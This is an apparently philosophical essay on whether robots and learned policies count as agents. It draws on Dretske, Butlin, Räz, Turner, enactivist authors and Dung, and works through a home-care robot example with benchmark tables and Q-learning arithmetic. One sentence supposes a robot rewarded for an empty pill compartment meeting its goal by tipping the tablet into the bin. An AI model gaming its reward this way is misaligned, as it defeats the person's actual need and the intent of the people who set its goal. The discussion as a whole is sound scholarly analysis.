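Several systems from 2026 do much better on LIBERO-PRO. The table gives their average success rates in per cent. Most of the figures come from *Video Prediction Policy 2*, and those for the reasoning model come from *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026).

| Model | Objects swapped | Task changed |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 21 | 1 |
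| π0.5, as tested by Chen and colleagues | 27 | 26 |
| Video Prediction Policy 2 | 42 | 48 |
| Reasoning model trained in simulation | 58 | 57 |

The two results for π0.5 on changed tasks differ so much partly because Chen and colleagues corrected how the test software delivers instructions to the model. Some of the early reports of total failure on these tasks may therefore reflect a fault in the test, and the later models' lead is probably smaller than it looks. The failures with swapped objects are stronger evidence, since they don't depend on a new instruction. On the swapped-object tests, *RageVLA* (2026) reports 59%, against 21% for π0.5.

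The reasoning model did worse than π0.5 on nuisance changes. It succeeded 73% of the time with reworded instructions and 60% with altered objects, while π0.5 succeeded about 96% of the time with both. This may be because a policy that uses the words and the picture to decide what to do has more chances to misread them than one that relies on habit and can ignore such changes. Averaging the two kinds of change would hide this difference.

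Language models that write programs for a robot have also done well. In *RHO* (2026), a coding agent with no training on LIBERO succeeded in 45% of 3,000 trials with swapped objects or changed tasks. In *ASPIRE* (2026), a system using Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached 95% on changed tasks that involved picking out a particular object, but only 45% on a group of tasks with more varied goals. It never opened the middle drawer.

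These figures show that training does not inevitably lead a model to replay familiar behaviour. But they come from simulated tabletops, and most of the models had extra training on LIBERO's narrow set of demonstrations, which makes replay more likely. A general model such as π0.7 might do better or worse in a real flat. Finding out would require the same kind of test there, with Ms Ferrer in an unexpected room and the pill box in an unexpected place.

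### Whose goal it is, and whether anything is felt

A robot would pass all these tests if it stopped bringing the tablet when the doctor cancelled it, switched to the screen when Ms Ferrer's hearing got worse, and found her wherever she was. Its behaviour would then be goal-directed, but the goal could still have come from Ms Ferrer, her doctor, her daughter or the manufacturer.

More tests can narrow down which goal the robot is pursuing. If Ms Ferrer asks the robot to stop the reminders and the doctor asks it to continue, its response will show whose instructions take priority. This doesn't settle whether the goal belongs to the robot in any sense or only to the people who trained and instructed it. Some philosophers think that depends on how the robot learned.

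The tests also don't show whether a robot has experiences. A rat that stops pressing for a food that made it ill presumably feels disgust, which may be part of why it stops. The robot stops because of a message about a prescription, and it could have the same devaluation index as the rat whether or not it feels anything.

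## Whether learning makes behaviour the robot's own

A robot that passes every test for pursuing a goal may still serve only its builders' goals, as an alarm clock does. Several philosophers argue that behaviour is a system's own action only if the system learned it, but they disagree about what kind of learning is enough.

### Behaviour governed by thought

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that action is behaviour governed by thought. On his view, the thought must cause the behaviour, and what the thought is about must help to explain it. When a singer's high note shatters a glass, by contrast, the meaning of the word she is singing doesn't help to explain why the glass breaks.

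Dretske believed that learning gives the content of a thought this role. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out his account as three conditions that an output must meet to be an action:

1. The system has a kind of internal state, R, that is correlated with some feature of its environment, E.
2. The system learns to produce the output when it is in R.
3. It learns this partly because R is correlated with E.

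Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Whenever red pellets are in view, the bird's visual system enters a certain state. While exploring, the bird pecks at a few and finds them tasty, and a connection forms between that state and pecking. If the state had come and gone at random, pecking during it would have brought food no more often than at other times, and no connection would have formed. The state's correlation with red pellets is therefore part of why it now makes the bird peck. In Dretske's terms, the state has come to represent red pellets, and the bird "believes" there are some in front of it.

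A thermostat meets only the first condition. Cold puts it into a state that turns on the heating, but an engineer made that connection. The timed reminder fails for the same reason, since a programmer connected its clock to its loudspeaker. The scarlet gilia, a plant that Dretske discusses, also fails. Its flowers change colour at the height of summer, so something inside the plant must track the season, but evolution linked that internal state to the colour change.

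### Handing over control

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, also concludes that agency requires learning, using an argument about control. He argues that an agent must own the mechanism that produces its behaviour, and that it comes to own this mechanism by learning. On this view a newborn baby is not yet an agent, but becomes one "by pushing the world, and by noting how the world pushes back". Räz's notion of agency is thin, close to minimal agency, and doesn't require consciousness or explicit reasons.

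He explores the idea with a computer model called projective simulation, which the physicist Hans Briegel and a colleague introduced in 2012. The model's memory is a network of "clips", short fragments of remembered percepts and actions. A percept activates one clip, which activates another with a certain probability, and so on until a clip triggers an action. In more elaborate versions, the model can also combine old clips into new ones and so, before acting, run through situations it has never experienced.

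Räz's main example is the invasion game. An attacker stands at one of a row of doors, shows an arrow pointing left or right, and moves one door in that direction. The defender, which the model controls, must move to the same door to block it. At first, nothing in the defender's memory links either arrow to a direction. It has one clip for each arrow and one for each move, and a connection from each arrow to each move. All four connections start with a weight of 1. The probability of moving right on seeing a right arrow is

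weight(right arrow → move right) / [weight(right arrow → move right) + weight(right arrow → move left)]

which is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5. Each successful block adds 1 to the connection that the defender has just used, and a failure adds nothing. After one success with the right arrow the probability is 2 / (2 + 1), or about 0.67, and after nine it is 10 / (10 + 1), or about 0.91. The full rule also lets the defender forget:

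new weight = old weight − f × (old weight − 1) + reward

Here f is a forgetting rate between 0 and 1 that pulls every weight back towards its starting value. Only the connection just used receives the reward.

In the first round, the designers have chosen everything except the outcome of a random draw, so Räz does not count the defender's move as an action. After many rounds, the probabilities reflect what happened between the defender and the attacker, and neither the designers nor chance set them directly. Räz calls these probabilities simple "reasons" of the model's own and calls the moves they produce rudimentary actions.

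Räz compares this defender with two others that cannot learn. One has fixed connections that always match the arrow, so it plays perfectly from the start, but its designers determined every move. The other moves at random and blocks half the attacks however long it plays. He then reverses the meaning of the arrows after 250 rounds. The fixed defender's success rate falls from 100% to zero and stays there. One learning defender's rate falls from above 90% to below 10%, then returns to its earlier level. Defenders with a higher forgetting rate recover sooner but never play as well.

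Even so, the designers keep a good deal of control. In a more flexible version of the model, which can generalise, learning determines slightly more of the behaviour.

| Part of the defender | Basic version | Version that generalises |
|---|---|---|
| What it can perceive and which moves it can make | Designers | Designers |
| Structure of its memory | Designers | Grows with experience, by a rule the designers wrote |
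| Learning rule | Designers | Designers |
| Strength of connections after training | Learning | Learning |

The flexible version adds clips for categories such as "any red arrow" or "any arrow pointing left". This matters in a game where arrows point in four directions and every arrow has a colour that the defender has never seen. The basic version treats each arrow as new, so it is right only one time in four however long it plays. The flexible version learns to ignore colour and respond to direction. Räz concludes that in this game only the flexible version has any claim to agency. A robot in Ms Ferrer's flat would face a similar problem, because no two evenings there would look exactly the same to its camera.

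Räz's argument becomes less convincing when he considers a cleverer fixed defender, which tries one move for each arrow, keeps that move if it works, and switches if it fails. This defender would cope with the reversal, but Räz denies that it is an agent, since its designers have decided how it responds to every possible history. The learning defender's rule is similar, though, because it fixes the probability of each next move given any history of arrows, moves and rewards.

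A better reason for treating them differently is that a learner's designers don't need to know the solution. Räz illustrates this with a maze of 6 by 9 squares. The model starts in one square and gets a reward only when it reaches a star, at least 14 moves away. Designers could store the best route to every possible target, but the number of routes grows rapidly as they allow for larger mazes and different walls. The learning model instead marks each connection it uses with a "glow" that fades with each move. When it reaches the star, each connection receives a share of the reward in proportion to its remaining glow, so the connections used most recently gain most. With practice, the model goes from several hundred moves per attempt to about 15.

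Briegel has also worked with the philosopher Thomas Müller on whether the model's choices are its own if they are partly random, since a random move can look like luck rather than something the defender did. They argue that the random steps differ from a coin toss outside the agent because they run through a memory that the agent's own past has shaped.

In *Projective Simulation in Action*, Briegel and Müller (2025) develop this into a book-length account of how agency fits into the physical world. They discuss how the model could be physically built and extended with quantum effects, and argue that indeterminism is a key resource for agency. Schmidtke (2025), in *Can a quantum system have agency?*, reads them as holding that quantum indeterminism in particular is key to genuine agency.

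Requiring genuine randomness would be demanding for a home robot, because ordinary computers usually calculate numbers that only look random. But the invasion game doesn't support this requirement, since a defender using calculated numbers should learn the arrows just as well. Räz keeps his thesis independent of the issue and points out that the model could run in a deterministic or an indeterministic world. Briegel and Müller claim to have shown that a coherent notion of agency is possible within modern science, which doesn't necessarily settle what human agency is based on.

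### Could evolution or design do the same?

Dennett objected to Dretske's learning requirement in *Ways of Establishing Harmony* (1991). As Butlin reports the objection, it is unclear why learning has to establish the link between environment, internal state and behaviour when evolution or a designer could establish the same link. If an engineer typed a trained defender's final weights into a new machine, both machines would respond to every arrow with the same probabilities, yet on Dretske's view only the trained one would be acting.

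A simple argument for the learning requirement is that thermostats and scarlet gilias would be agents without it. Butlin rightly finds this unsatisfying, because other requirements would exclude them too. For instance, one could require flexible behaviour without specifying where the flexibility came from.

A better reply appeals to autonomy. Butlin, following Russell and Norvig's textbook, takes a system to be autonomous to the extent that it doesn't depend on what its designers knew. The timed reminder works only because its programmer knew when Ms Ferrer takes her tablet. If her doctor moves the tablet to nine o'clock, the reminder will be an hour early until someone changes the setting. A robot that learns when she takes it could correct itself. An inherited response is like the timed reminder in this respect, since it depends on information that shaped the organism before it had any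 experience.

This explains why learning matters but doesn't give a sharp boundary. The hand-written planner can discover that the pill box is in the kitchen, which its programmer didn't know, although it relies on the programmer's description of what each action does. Butlin grants Dretske the learning requirement for the sake of argument, and admits that a full defence of it needs more. So the claim that agency requires learning has weaker support than the claim that learning makes a system a better candidate for agency.

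Dretske did not expect his account to support attributing agency to machines. He wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial comes from learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already discussed artificial networks that learn.

### An image classifier that passes the test

Butlin's main objection is that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it gives each category a probability for each picture. The computer then compares these probabilities with the correct label and adjusts the network's weights.

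After training on enough pictures, AlexNet has a pattern of activity that correlates with pictures of pandas. Because of this correlation, it has learned to output "panda" when the pattern occurs. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything. The robot that learned to carry the pill box to the armchair after the news would meet them too. One of its internal states correlates with the end of the news, and training linked that state to the movement because of the correlation.

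According to Butlin, AlexNet is not sensitive to the consequences of its outputs. Labelling one picture a panda does not affect which picture comes next, and the feedback gives the right answer for the current picture. In reinforcement learning, a system's action affects the situation it faces next, and the feedback consists of that situation and a reward. To do well, the system must learn to reach situations where it can earn a reward later, even if getting there earns nothing. Butlin calls outputs "instrumental" when a system produces them for this reason.

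He concludes that something is an agent if and only if it responds selectively to its inputs as a result of a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. The process is sensitive to instrumental value if it uses information about which outputs lead to which inputs and its function is to increase a particular kind of feedback over a whole episode.

### How credit reaches an earlier action

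One common method, Q-learning, shows how training can be sensitive to instrumental value. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. After each action it calculates an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the system has just received, γ is the discount factor, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation. The system then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the better one, and the learning rate determines how far.

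Suppose Ms Ferrer's robot first fetches the pill box, for which it receives no reward, and then hands it to her. When she takes the tablet, the robot receives a reward of 10 and the attempt ends. Both estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the learning rate is 0.5, so each update removes half the error.

On the first evening, fetching the box produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so its value doesn't change. Handing it over produces an error of 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, so the value of that action rises to 5. On the second evening, fetching leads to a situation where the best action is already worth 5. The error is now 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the value of fetching rises to 2.25.

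| After evening | Value of fetching the box | Value of handing it over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| Many evenings | 9 | 10 |

Fetching the box gains value only because of what it makes possible. Suppose the robot could instead call "Take your tablet" from across the room. This earns 1 point because Ms Ferrer thanks it, but the attempt then ends without her taking the tablet, so the value of calling out can never rise above 1. From the second evening on, the robot would value fetching the box more than calling out, even though fetching brings no immediate reward. Behaviour cloning does not assign value to actions in this way, because it only compares the robot's movements with the carer's.

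Other methods also pass Butlin's test. In Monte Carlo control, the system averages the reward that followed each action over many attempts. If fetching the box led to 10 points on three evenings out of four and nothing on the fourth, its value would be 7.5, ignoring the discount. Model-based methods learn what each action leads to and then look several steps ahead. The planner in Ms Ferrer's flat looks ahead too, but it fails the test because a programmer supplied its description of the actions. It would be a much better candidate if it had learned from its own attempts that a reminder often doesn't lead to "tablet taken".

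Butlin's test also excludes some systems that learn from rewards. In a bandit problem, a system learns which of several options brings the most reward, but its choices don't change the situation it faces next. A robot that only learned which of three chimes gets Ms Ferrer's attention would be solving a bandit problem. Räz's basic defender would probably also fail the test, because its move doesn't affect the next arrow. His maze-runner would count as an agent, since each move determines where it is next and the glow spreads the reward back along the route.

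### Functions and goals

Butlin uses this distinction to explain where a system's goals come from. A heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection preserved hearts that pumped, and a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning. But something can persist because of its effects without having those effects as its function. A leak in a gas hose may persist because the gas poisons anyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin thinks training resembles natural selection closely enough to create real functions, since it preserves the weights that produce the right feedback and can build up complex abilities.

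On Butlin's account, a whole system has a goal when training shapes its outputs according to what they contribute to reward over a series of interactions. A heart has a function, but it isn't an agent because it is only a part of the body.

This gives a reasonably clear sense in which a robot could have a standard of its own to meet. A cloned robot that carries the pill box to an empty armchair, exactly as in its recordings, has done what it was trained to copy, and it fails only by the standards of the people who wanted the tablet taken. If a robot trained on the results of its own actions does the same and receives no reward, it also fails by a standard that comes from its own training.

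However, that standard is reward, which may not match what Ms Ferrer needs. If the engineers rewarded the robot whenever the pill compartment was empty, it could meet its goal by tipping the tablet into the bin.

Butlin says he is not describing the difference between goal-directed behaviour and habit, so his account and the tests in the previous section can lead to opposite conclusions. A robot trained by rewards might keep bringing a cancelled tablet, but Butlin would still count it as acting. A robot trained by behaviour cloning might pass all of those tests, yet he would deny that it acts. A follower of Dennett, who looks at how well a goal predicts behaviour, would find that denial hard to accept.

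### Cloned robots and robots that learn from results

A purely behaviour-cloned policy learns by supervised learning, as AlexNet does, so Butlin's argument that reinforcement learning produces agents doesn't straightforwardly extend to it. Unlike AlexNet's outputs, though, a cloned robot's outputs affect its later inputs, because moving changes what its cameras show.

Butlin discusses two similar cases. One is a language model that has learned only to predict the next word of existing texts. In use, each word it produces becomes part of its input, but this didn't happen during training, so the model couldn't have learned to exploit it. The other is a system that learns by supervised learning to copy everything a reinforcement-learning agent does. Butlin denies that this mimic is an agent, even if it behaves identically, because the consequences of actions affected its learning only indirectly,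 by shaping the behaviour of the agent it copied.

The robots that Amin and colleagues trained to make espresso are better candidates for agency. They too learned by copying recorded actions, but these actions had labels that depended on how well things went afterwards, and many of them came from the robots' own attempts. Butlin's test applies to the whole learning process, which in this case uses information about what the robot's actions lead to.

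π0.7 is a borderline case. It copied recordings of those robots, which makes it partly a mimic, but through its quality labels, information about how attempts turned out also shapes what it does. Butlin's two conditions don't specify how much of this information a process must use, or whether it has to concern the robot's own attempts.

### Demonstrations that show the consequences

Someone might object that demonstrations also contain information about consequences. A recording can show a carer fetching a glass of water because Ms Ferrer will need it to swallow the tablet, and then Ms Ferrer drinking it. A policy trained on many such recordings might learn that the glass comes before the tablet.

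Butlin would answer that the data contain the information, but it doesn't affect which actions the training favours. When the carer turns towards the tap, ordinary cloning rewards the robot for turning too, whatever happens later. Predicting a longer stretch of movement wouldn't change this. Butlin denies that translation programs show agency when they compare several complete sentences before choosing one, because they choose the sentence as a single output and not for its effect on later inputs. Similarly, a robot that predicts a whole second of movement may just be matching a longer piece of the recording.

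He does describe a way in which prediction could lead to agency. A chatbot trained on human conversations might predict how a user would respond to each possible remark. If it could also judge which resulting conversation was best and choose its remark accordingly, its remarks would be instrumental. A robot would likewise need to predict what would follow from waking Ms Ferrer or letting her sleep, and compare the outcomes. π0.7 can generate pictures of a finished subtask, which is a step in this direction, but they show one target rather than alternatives to compare.

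The objection is stronger if engineers select the recordings. Suppose they keep only the evenings when Ms Ferrer took her tablet and delete the rest. The training formula is the same, but results now determine which movements the robot copies. If the deleted recordings include the robot's own failed attempts, this is a crude form of learning from results. But if all the recordings show carers, the selection depends on the results of the carers' actions, and the robot hasn't yet acted. The difference between supervised and reinforcement learning is therefore a useful guide for Butlin's purposes, but the important question is whose results affect the training and how.

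### After learning stops

Most current robots don't learn in people's homes, because their weights are frozen before delivery. Butlin considers two views of what makes such a system an agent. If agents are things that can learn to act for instrumental reasons, a system stops being an agent when its weights are frozen. If agents are things that perform actions, and an action is an output with the right kind of history, a system with frozen weights can still be an agent.

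Butlin prefers the second view, because what a system does now still depends on what it learned. This view fits the common judgement that someone who can no longer form new memories still acts when she makes tea. It also means that a robot becomes an agent gradually, because learning explains almost nothing it does during its first random attempts but explains more as training goes on.

Others place more weight on continued adaptation. Räz requires that the mechanism behind an agent's actions be able to change through interaction with its environment. Read strictly, this requirement excludes a frozen policy. Kenton and colleagues generally count the training process, rather than the finished policy, as the agent. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticises the field for treating learning as finding the solution to a task rather than as adaptation.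 On that view, a robot whose weights never change lacks something central to agency, however well it performs.

Butlin argues that if we ignore a robot's history and look only at what happens just before it acts, such as whether it reasons about its options, it is hard to distinguish the image classifier AlexNet from DQN, which learned to play Atari games by Q-learning. Neither does much reasoning about a particular output, but DQN presses a button because of what pressing it led to in training.

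If agency depends on a history of learning, a perfect replica of an adult human that formed by chance in a swamp would not immediately be an agent, because it would have no such history. Butlin accepts this odd consequence.

Ms Ferrer's robot raises a more practical version of this problem. Its weights may come from practice by other robots in a laboratory, and the company may have copied them to thousands of homes. The earlier learning explains what her robot does, so unlike the replica it doesn't work by chance, but it has never learned anything from its own actions. Whether it has the right history depends on whether the system is the policy, which has that history wherever it runs, or the individual robot, in which case only the laboratory robots have it. Butlin says he is concerned with particular implementations and not with algorithms in the abstract, which makes it harder to avoid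 the question of what counts as the system.

### Turner's objection to the word "agent"

Researchers in reinforcement learning routinely call any system they train an "agent". *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* (Turner) compares this to a detective who calls a suspect "the criminal". The term "agent" was already in use by 1995, long before anyone had studied what current training methods produce inside large neural networks. Turner recommends the neutral word "policy" until there is evidence about how a particular system works.

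Turner thinks the important question is whether the policy plans internally towards a goal that it represents. He lists several reasons to think that reinforcement learning might produce such policies, but considers most of them weak. For example, it can teach a simulated robot a backflip that no person could demonstrate, but this may only mean that it provides a training signal where demonstrations can't. A policy's behaviour also affects the data that it later learns from, which might lead it to set up its own future behaviour, but Turner calls his thoughts on this vague. He gives some weight to the apparent similarity between reinforcement learning and how humans and other animals learn. He leans towards thinking that reinforcement learning can combine existing abilities into the pursuit of goals, but he doesn't regard this as established.

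A reader of Turner's essay argues that sparse rewards favour planning. Supervised learning gives detailed feedback on each output, so a network learns little that doesn't improve its next prediction. A robot that receives a single reward at the end of an evening has to learn many intermediate steps by itself, and an internal representation of the goal could help. This is a plausible reason to expect more planning in robots that learn from results, but only examining a particular network could show whether it plans. Chen and colleagues took a step towards this with an experiment that replaced part of a model's internal calculations.

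Turner and Butlin disagree less than they seem to, because they ask different questions. Ms Ferrer's hand-written planner searches for steps towards an explicit goal, so Turner could call its computation agentic as soon as he saw the code. Butlin would deny that it is an agent, because it never learned. A robot trained by Q-learning might have no internal plan, only a large set of reactions shaped by past rewards. Butlin would call it an agent, while Turner would keep calling it a policy. A cloned robot that had learned to predict carers on hundreds of different evenings might plan internally, although Butlin would still call it a mimic. This possibility fits Turner's warning that a system may pursue goals even if it was built without reinforcement learning.

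Another reader objects that a policy cannot be an agent, because it is only a function from inputs to outputs. If anything is an agent, it is the running system, with the policy connected to sensors and motors. This correction is helpful for robots, whose weights may be stored on a distant server. The weights do nothing for Ms Ferrer until a computer runs the policy and a machine in her living room carries out the movements.

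## What else agency may require

Suppose Ms Ferrer's robot has learned from the results of its own actions and passes every behavioural test for pursuing a goal. Some philosophers would still not call it an agent. They want to know whether it works out what would happen if it acted differently, whether anything is at stake for it, or whether it is conscious of what it is doing.

### Working out what would happen

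A robot trained by Q-learning can choose actions using its stored values alone, with no information about where each action leads. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, holds that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. He adds that some can also act for reasons, namely those that use a model of their environment to predict the results of the available actions before choosing one (forward search).

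Such a system can calculate the value of an action a in situation s as

Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, V(s′) is how good that situation is, and the sum runs over all situations that could follow.

Suppose Ms Ferrer is asleep at eight. In the robot's model, a taken tablet has a value of 10, an angry refusal −4 and an untaken tablet 0. If the robot wakes her, she is equally likely to take the tablet or refuse angrily. If it waits for her to stir, she takes the tablet with probability 0.8 and otherwise sleeps on. When her doctor cancels the prescription, the value of a taken tablet changes to −10 and the rest of the model stays the same.

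| Action | Value before cancellation | Value after cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Wake her now | 3 | −7 |
| Wait, then remind her | 8 | −8 |
| Leave her alone | 0 | 0 |

Without further practice, the robot waits on the first evening and leaves her alone after the cancellation. A Q-learner's stored value for bringing the tablet would stay high until bad results lowered it.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, reports that Butlin calls this acting for reasons because the system represents facts that count in favour of its actions, given its goals, and acts on them. In the example, one such fact is that Ms Ferrer usually takes her tablet once she has woken by herself. Dung agrees that the ability matters but thinks it amounts only to goal-directed control, which devaluation tests are meant to detect. On the traditional view, reasons for action are beliefs and desires that belong to the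 person. But the brain also predicts the results of movements using states that a person can neither reflect on nor experience. If prediction were enough for intentional action, the behaviour those states produce might count as intentional too.

In *Agency as a functional kind*, Davoody Beni (2026) gives prediction a more central role. Davoody Beni argues that the essential property of agency is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions, which represent what would happen if one acted in different ways. This property is called "super-explanatory" because it alone explains the others that agents share, much as atomic number does for gold. Members of a functional kind are grouped by what they do, whatever they are made of, and Davoody Beni intends the definition to cover both natural and artificial agents.

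Taken at face value, Davoody Beni's definition includes Ms Ferrer's hand-written planner, which works out what would be true if the robot went to the kitchen. It seems to exclude a Q-learner that has only stored values. Butlin's earlier account, which requires learning, excludes the planner and includes the Q-learner. People often act out of habit without comparing outcomes, so Davoody Beni's definition is plausible only if an agent can have the ability to compare them without using it every time it acts.

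Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, want a minimal notion of agency that people can check by inspection. They require actions to be grounded in beliefs and desires, to follow coherently from a model of the world, and to be causally traceable to the system's internal states. The planner's actions are easy to trace, because a programmer can follow every step from the goal to the trip to the kitchen. The actions of a network with five billion weights are much harder to trace with today's tools. The condition would exclude very little if it required only that actions be traceable in principle.

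### Whether anything is at stake

A robot can model possible outcomes without any of them mattering to it. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) think that something must matter to an agent, and they look to living things for an explanation. Their view belongs to enactivism, which ties agency to the way organisms maintain themselves. They set three conditions for agency: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

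Individuality means that a system defines itself as distinct from its surroundings, rather than being defined by an observer. A table, pen, computer and lamp make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues think the same is true of robots, except that a robot's parts are bolted together and move as a unit. They argue that relying on observers leads to a regress, since an observer who is an agent would need another observer, and so on. But on their own view, living things define themselves, so the regress would end at the first living observer. The argument therefore shows that some agents must define themselves, but not that all must.

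Interactional asymmetry means that the system is a source of activity. Barandiaran and colleagues first consider whether an agent must supply the energy for its actions, but a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. They then consider statistical measures of influence, which would struggle to distinguish someone diving off a cliff from someone falling. Their own proposal is that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other:

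dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent, E the state of the environment, and Q the set of conditions that govern how they interact. The first two equations treat the agent and the environment alike. The third applies only for a period T, when the agent changes some of those conditions, p. The diver's leg muscles do this by ending contact with the rock. A robot also seems to do this when it closes the living-room door before mentioning the tablet, so that a neighbour in the hall can't hear.

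Normativity is a harder requirement for a robot to meet. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from inside the body, but they are not actions because they don't serve any of the person's goals or norms. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an agent's norms must come from its own organisation. A bacterium continually rebuilds itself, including its membrane, and must find food to keep doing so. Some conditions are therefore good or bad for it regardless of what any observer wants.

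Barandiaran and colleagues require a network of processes that depend on one another and would run down in isolation. Ms Ferrer's robot has to recharge, which looks similar, but its camera and wheels don't keep each other in existence. A robot with a flat battery can stand in a cupboard for a year and then start again.

They regard life as sufficient for agency but not necessary, and suggest that patterns of brain activity or social habits could also form self-sustaining networks. A robot might come closer to having such a network if its skills supported one another and faded without practice. Most current robots don't lose skills this way, because their weights are fixed after training.

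Enactivists have applied these ideas to recent AI. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports that Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) conclude in *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* that current language models are not agents. Putting such a model in a robot would presumably not change this unless the robot also maintained itself.

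*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a significant shift, because the system can assess whole sequences of its own behaviour instead of just checking whether predefined conditions hold. But the paper bases norms on a system's need to maintain itself, and by that standard a reward chosen by engineers still comes from outside the system.

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) makes the stronger claim that norms cannot genuinely govern a system based on optimisation. On this view, a robot that keeps Ms Ferrer's medication private is a sophisticated instrument whose outputs only mimic a commitment to privacy. The objection concerns the robot's architecture, so good behaviour alone could not refute it.

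The example of tremors is a good reason to think that agents need norms, but a weaker reason to think that the norms must come from self-maintenance, because a norm established by training can also distinguish tremors from actions. If a loose motor makes the robot's arm shake, the shaking does not help to get the tablet taken, but reaching for the pill box does.

### Consciousness and reflection

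A company can buy property and sue people, although it presumably has no conscious experience. Philosophers disagree about whether it is an agent, and their arguments apply to robots too. Fourie describes Velasquez's view that people literally have beliefs and purposes because they have conscious minds, while companies have them only in an "as if" sense. List instead requires that a system represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and that it be able to act on both. He thinks that firms and courts can be agents in this sense, and that electronic systems could be too.

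Dung leaves consciousness out of his definition of agency for two reasons. Consciousness is hard to investigate, so including it would make agency just as hard to establish. A separate concept of agency can also explain how systems differ in ways unrelated to experience. These are good reasons to study the two separately, but they don't show that a system could have every form of agency without being conscious, a question Dung leaves open.

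Dung is more demanding about acting for reasons. First, the system must have beliefs, and he borrows his conditions for belief from the philosophers Newen and Starzak. A belief must have some internal structure, respond to new evidence, and combine with different beliefs and motives. For example, the robot's belief that Ms Ferrer is in bed should affect both where it takes the pill box and whether it starts vacuuming. Dung thinks that some present or near-future reinforcement learners with models of their environment might meet these conditions.

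The system must also be able to reflect on its reasons and accept or reject them. Ms Ferrer's robot would have to consider whether getting her to take the tablet is a good enough reason to wake her, and let her sleep if it concluded that it wasn't. A written doubt, like a written reason for following a rule, counts for little unless it changes what the robot does. Dung proposes that beliefs and reflection together are sufficient for intentional agency, but doesn't claim that both are necessary.

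### Comparing three robots

Dung combines several of these ideas into a profile with five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness is minimal if ascribing a goal helps to explain how the system seeks out or maintains certain states. It is high if the system represents the value of outcomes separately from the effects of its actions, and uses both to choose.
- Autonomy is minimal if the system can start acting without a prompt, and high if it also relies mainly on what it has learned.
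- Efficacy, or direct impact on the world, is low if a person supervises and corrects the system, and high if it succeeds in the physical world without help.
- Planning requires the system to have learned that some actions are useful for what they make possible later. It increases with how far ahead the system can plan.
- Intentionality is the ability to act for reasons in the demanding sense just described.

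Dung doesn't discuss Ms Ferrer's robots, but his definitions suggest the following ratings. The learned robot in the table trained on the results of its own attempts, and its weights have been fixed since.

| Dimension | Scripted reminder | Hand-written planner | Learned home robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | None: the timer setting already predicts what it does | High, in a simple form: it represents its goal and the effects of its actions separately | At least minimal: it reaches the same outcome in different ways; high only if it compares outcomes |
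| Autonomy | None: it starts by itself at 20:00, but has no goal to pursue | Minimal: it starts by itself, but programmers told it what its actions do | More than minimal: it learned how to act, but people chose its goal and its learning has stopped |
| Efficacy | None: it only speaks, and a person must do the rest | Low: it can carry the pill box, but people have to correct its model when the flat changes in ways it can't detect | Low: it can carry the pill box, but fails too often to work unsupervised |
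| Planning | None: it takes no steps towards a later result | None: it learned nothing about which steps are useful | Minimal: it learned that fetching the box pays off later |
| Intentionality | None: it has no beliefs | None: it cannot question its goal | None shown: it may have simple beliefs, but there is no evidence that it reflects on its reasons |

Starting by itself does not count towards the reminder's agency because Dung thinks the other four dimensions presuppose some goal-directedness. Otherwise a robot that moved completely at random could count as autonomous.

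The planner scores lower on planning than the learned robot, which is odd because planning is all it does. Following Butlin, Dung holds that behaviour that exploits the usefulness of earlier steps contributes to agency only if the system learned it, because otherwise it wouldn't be flexible enough. Yet the planner can find a new sequence of steps on an evening when something happens that no programmer foresaw. The learning requirement also fits awkwardly with Dung's principle that an account of agency should be largely neutral about where agency comes from. If he dropped the requirement, the planner would score at least as well on planning as the learned robot.

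Under Dung's rules, one system has more agency than another overall only if it ranks at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. The planner and the learned robot both have more agency than the reminder. Neither necessarily has more than the other, because the planner may rank higher on goal-directedness while the learned robot ranks higher on autonomy and planning.

### Whether a robot "really" has agency

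Each of these ratings depends on earlier choices, such as whether a remote server counts as part of the robot. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of agency depends on such choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from conditions much like those of Barandiaran and colleagues, but treat adaptivity as a fourth, and claim that judging whether a system meets any of the four requires a prior choice.

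The first choice is where the system ends. Abel and colleagues mention the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Ms Ferrer's robot could likewise include or exclude the server that runs its policy and the memory that stores her habits. The second choice is which variables to use when tracing an action to its source. With Kenton and colleagues' method, changing the variables can change whether any agent is found.

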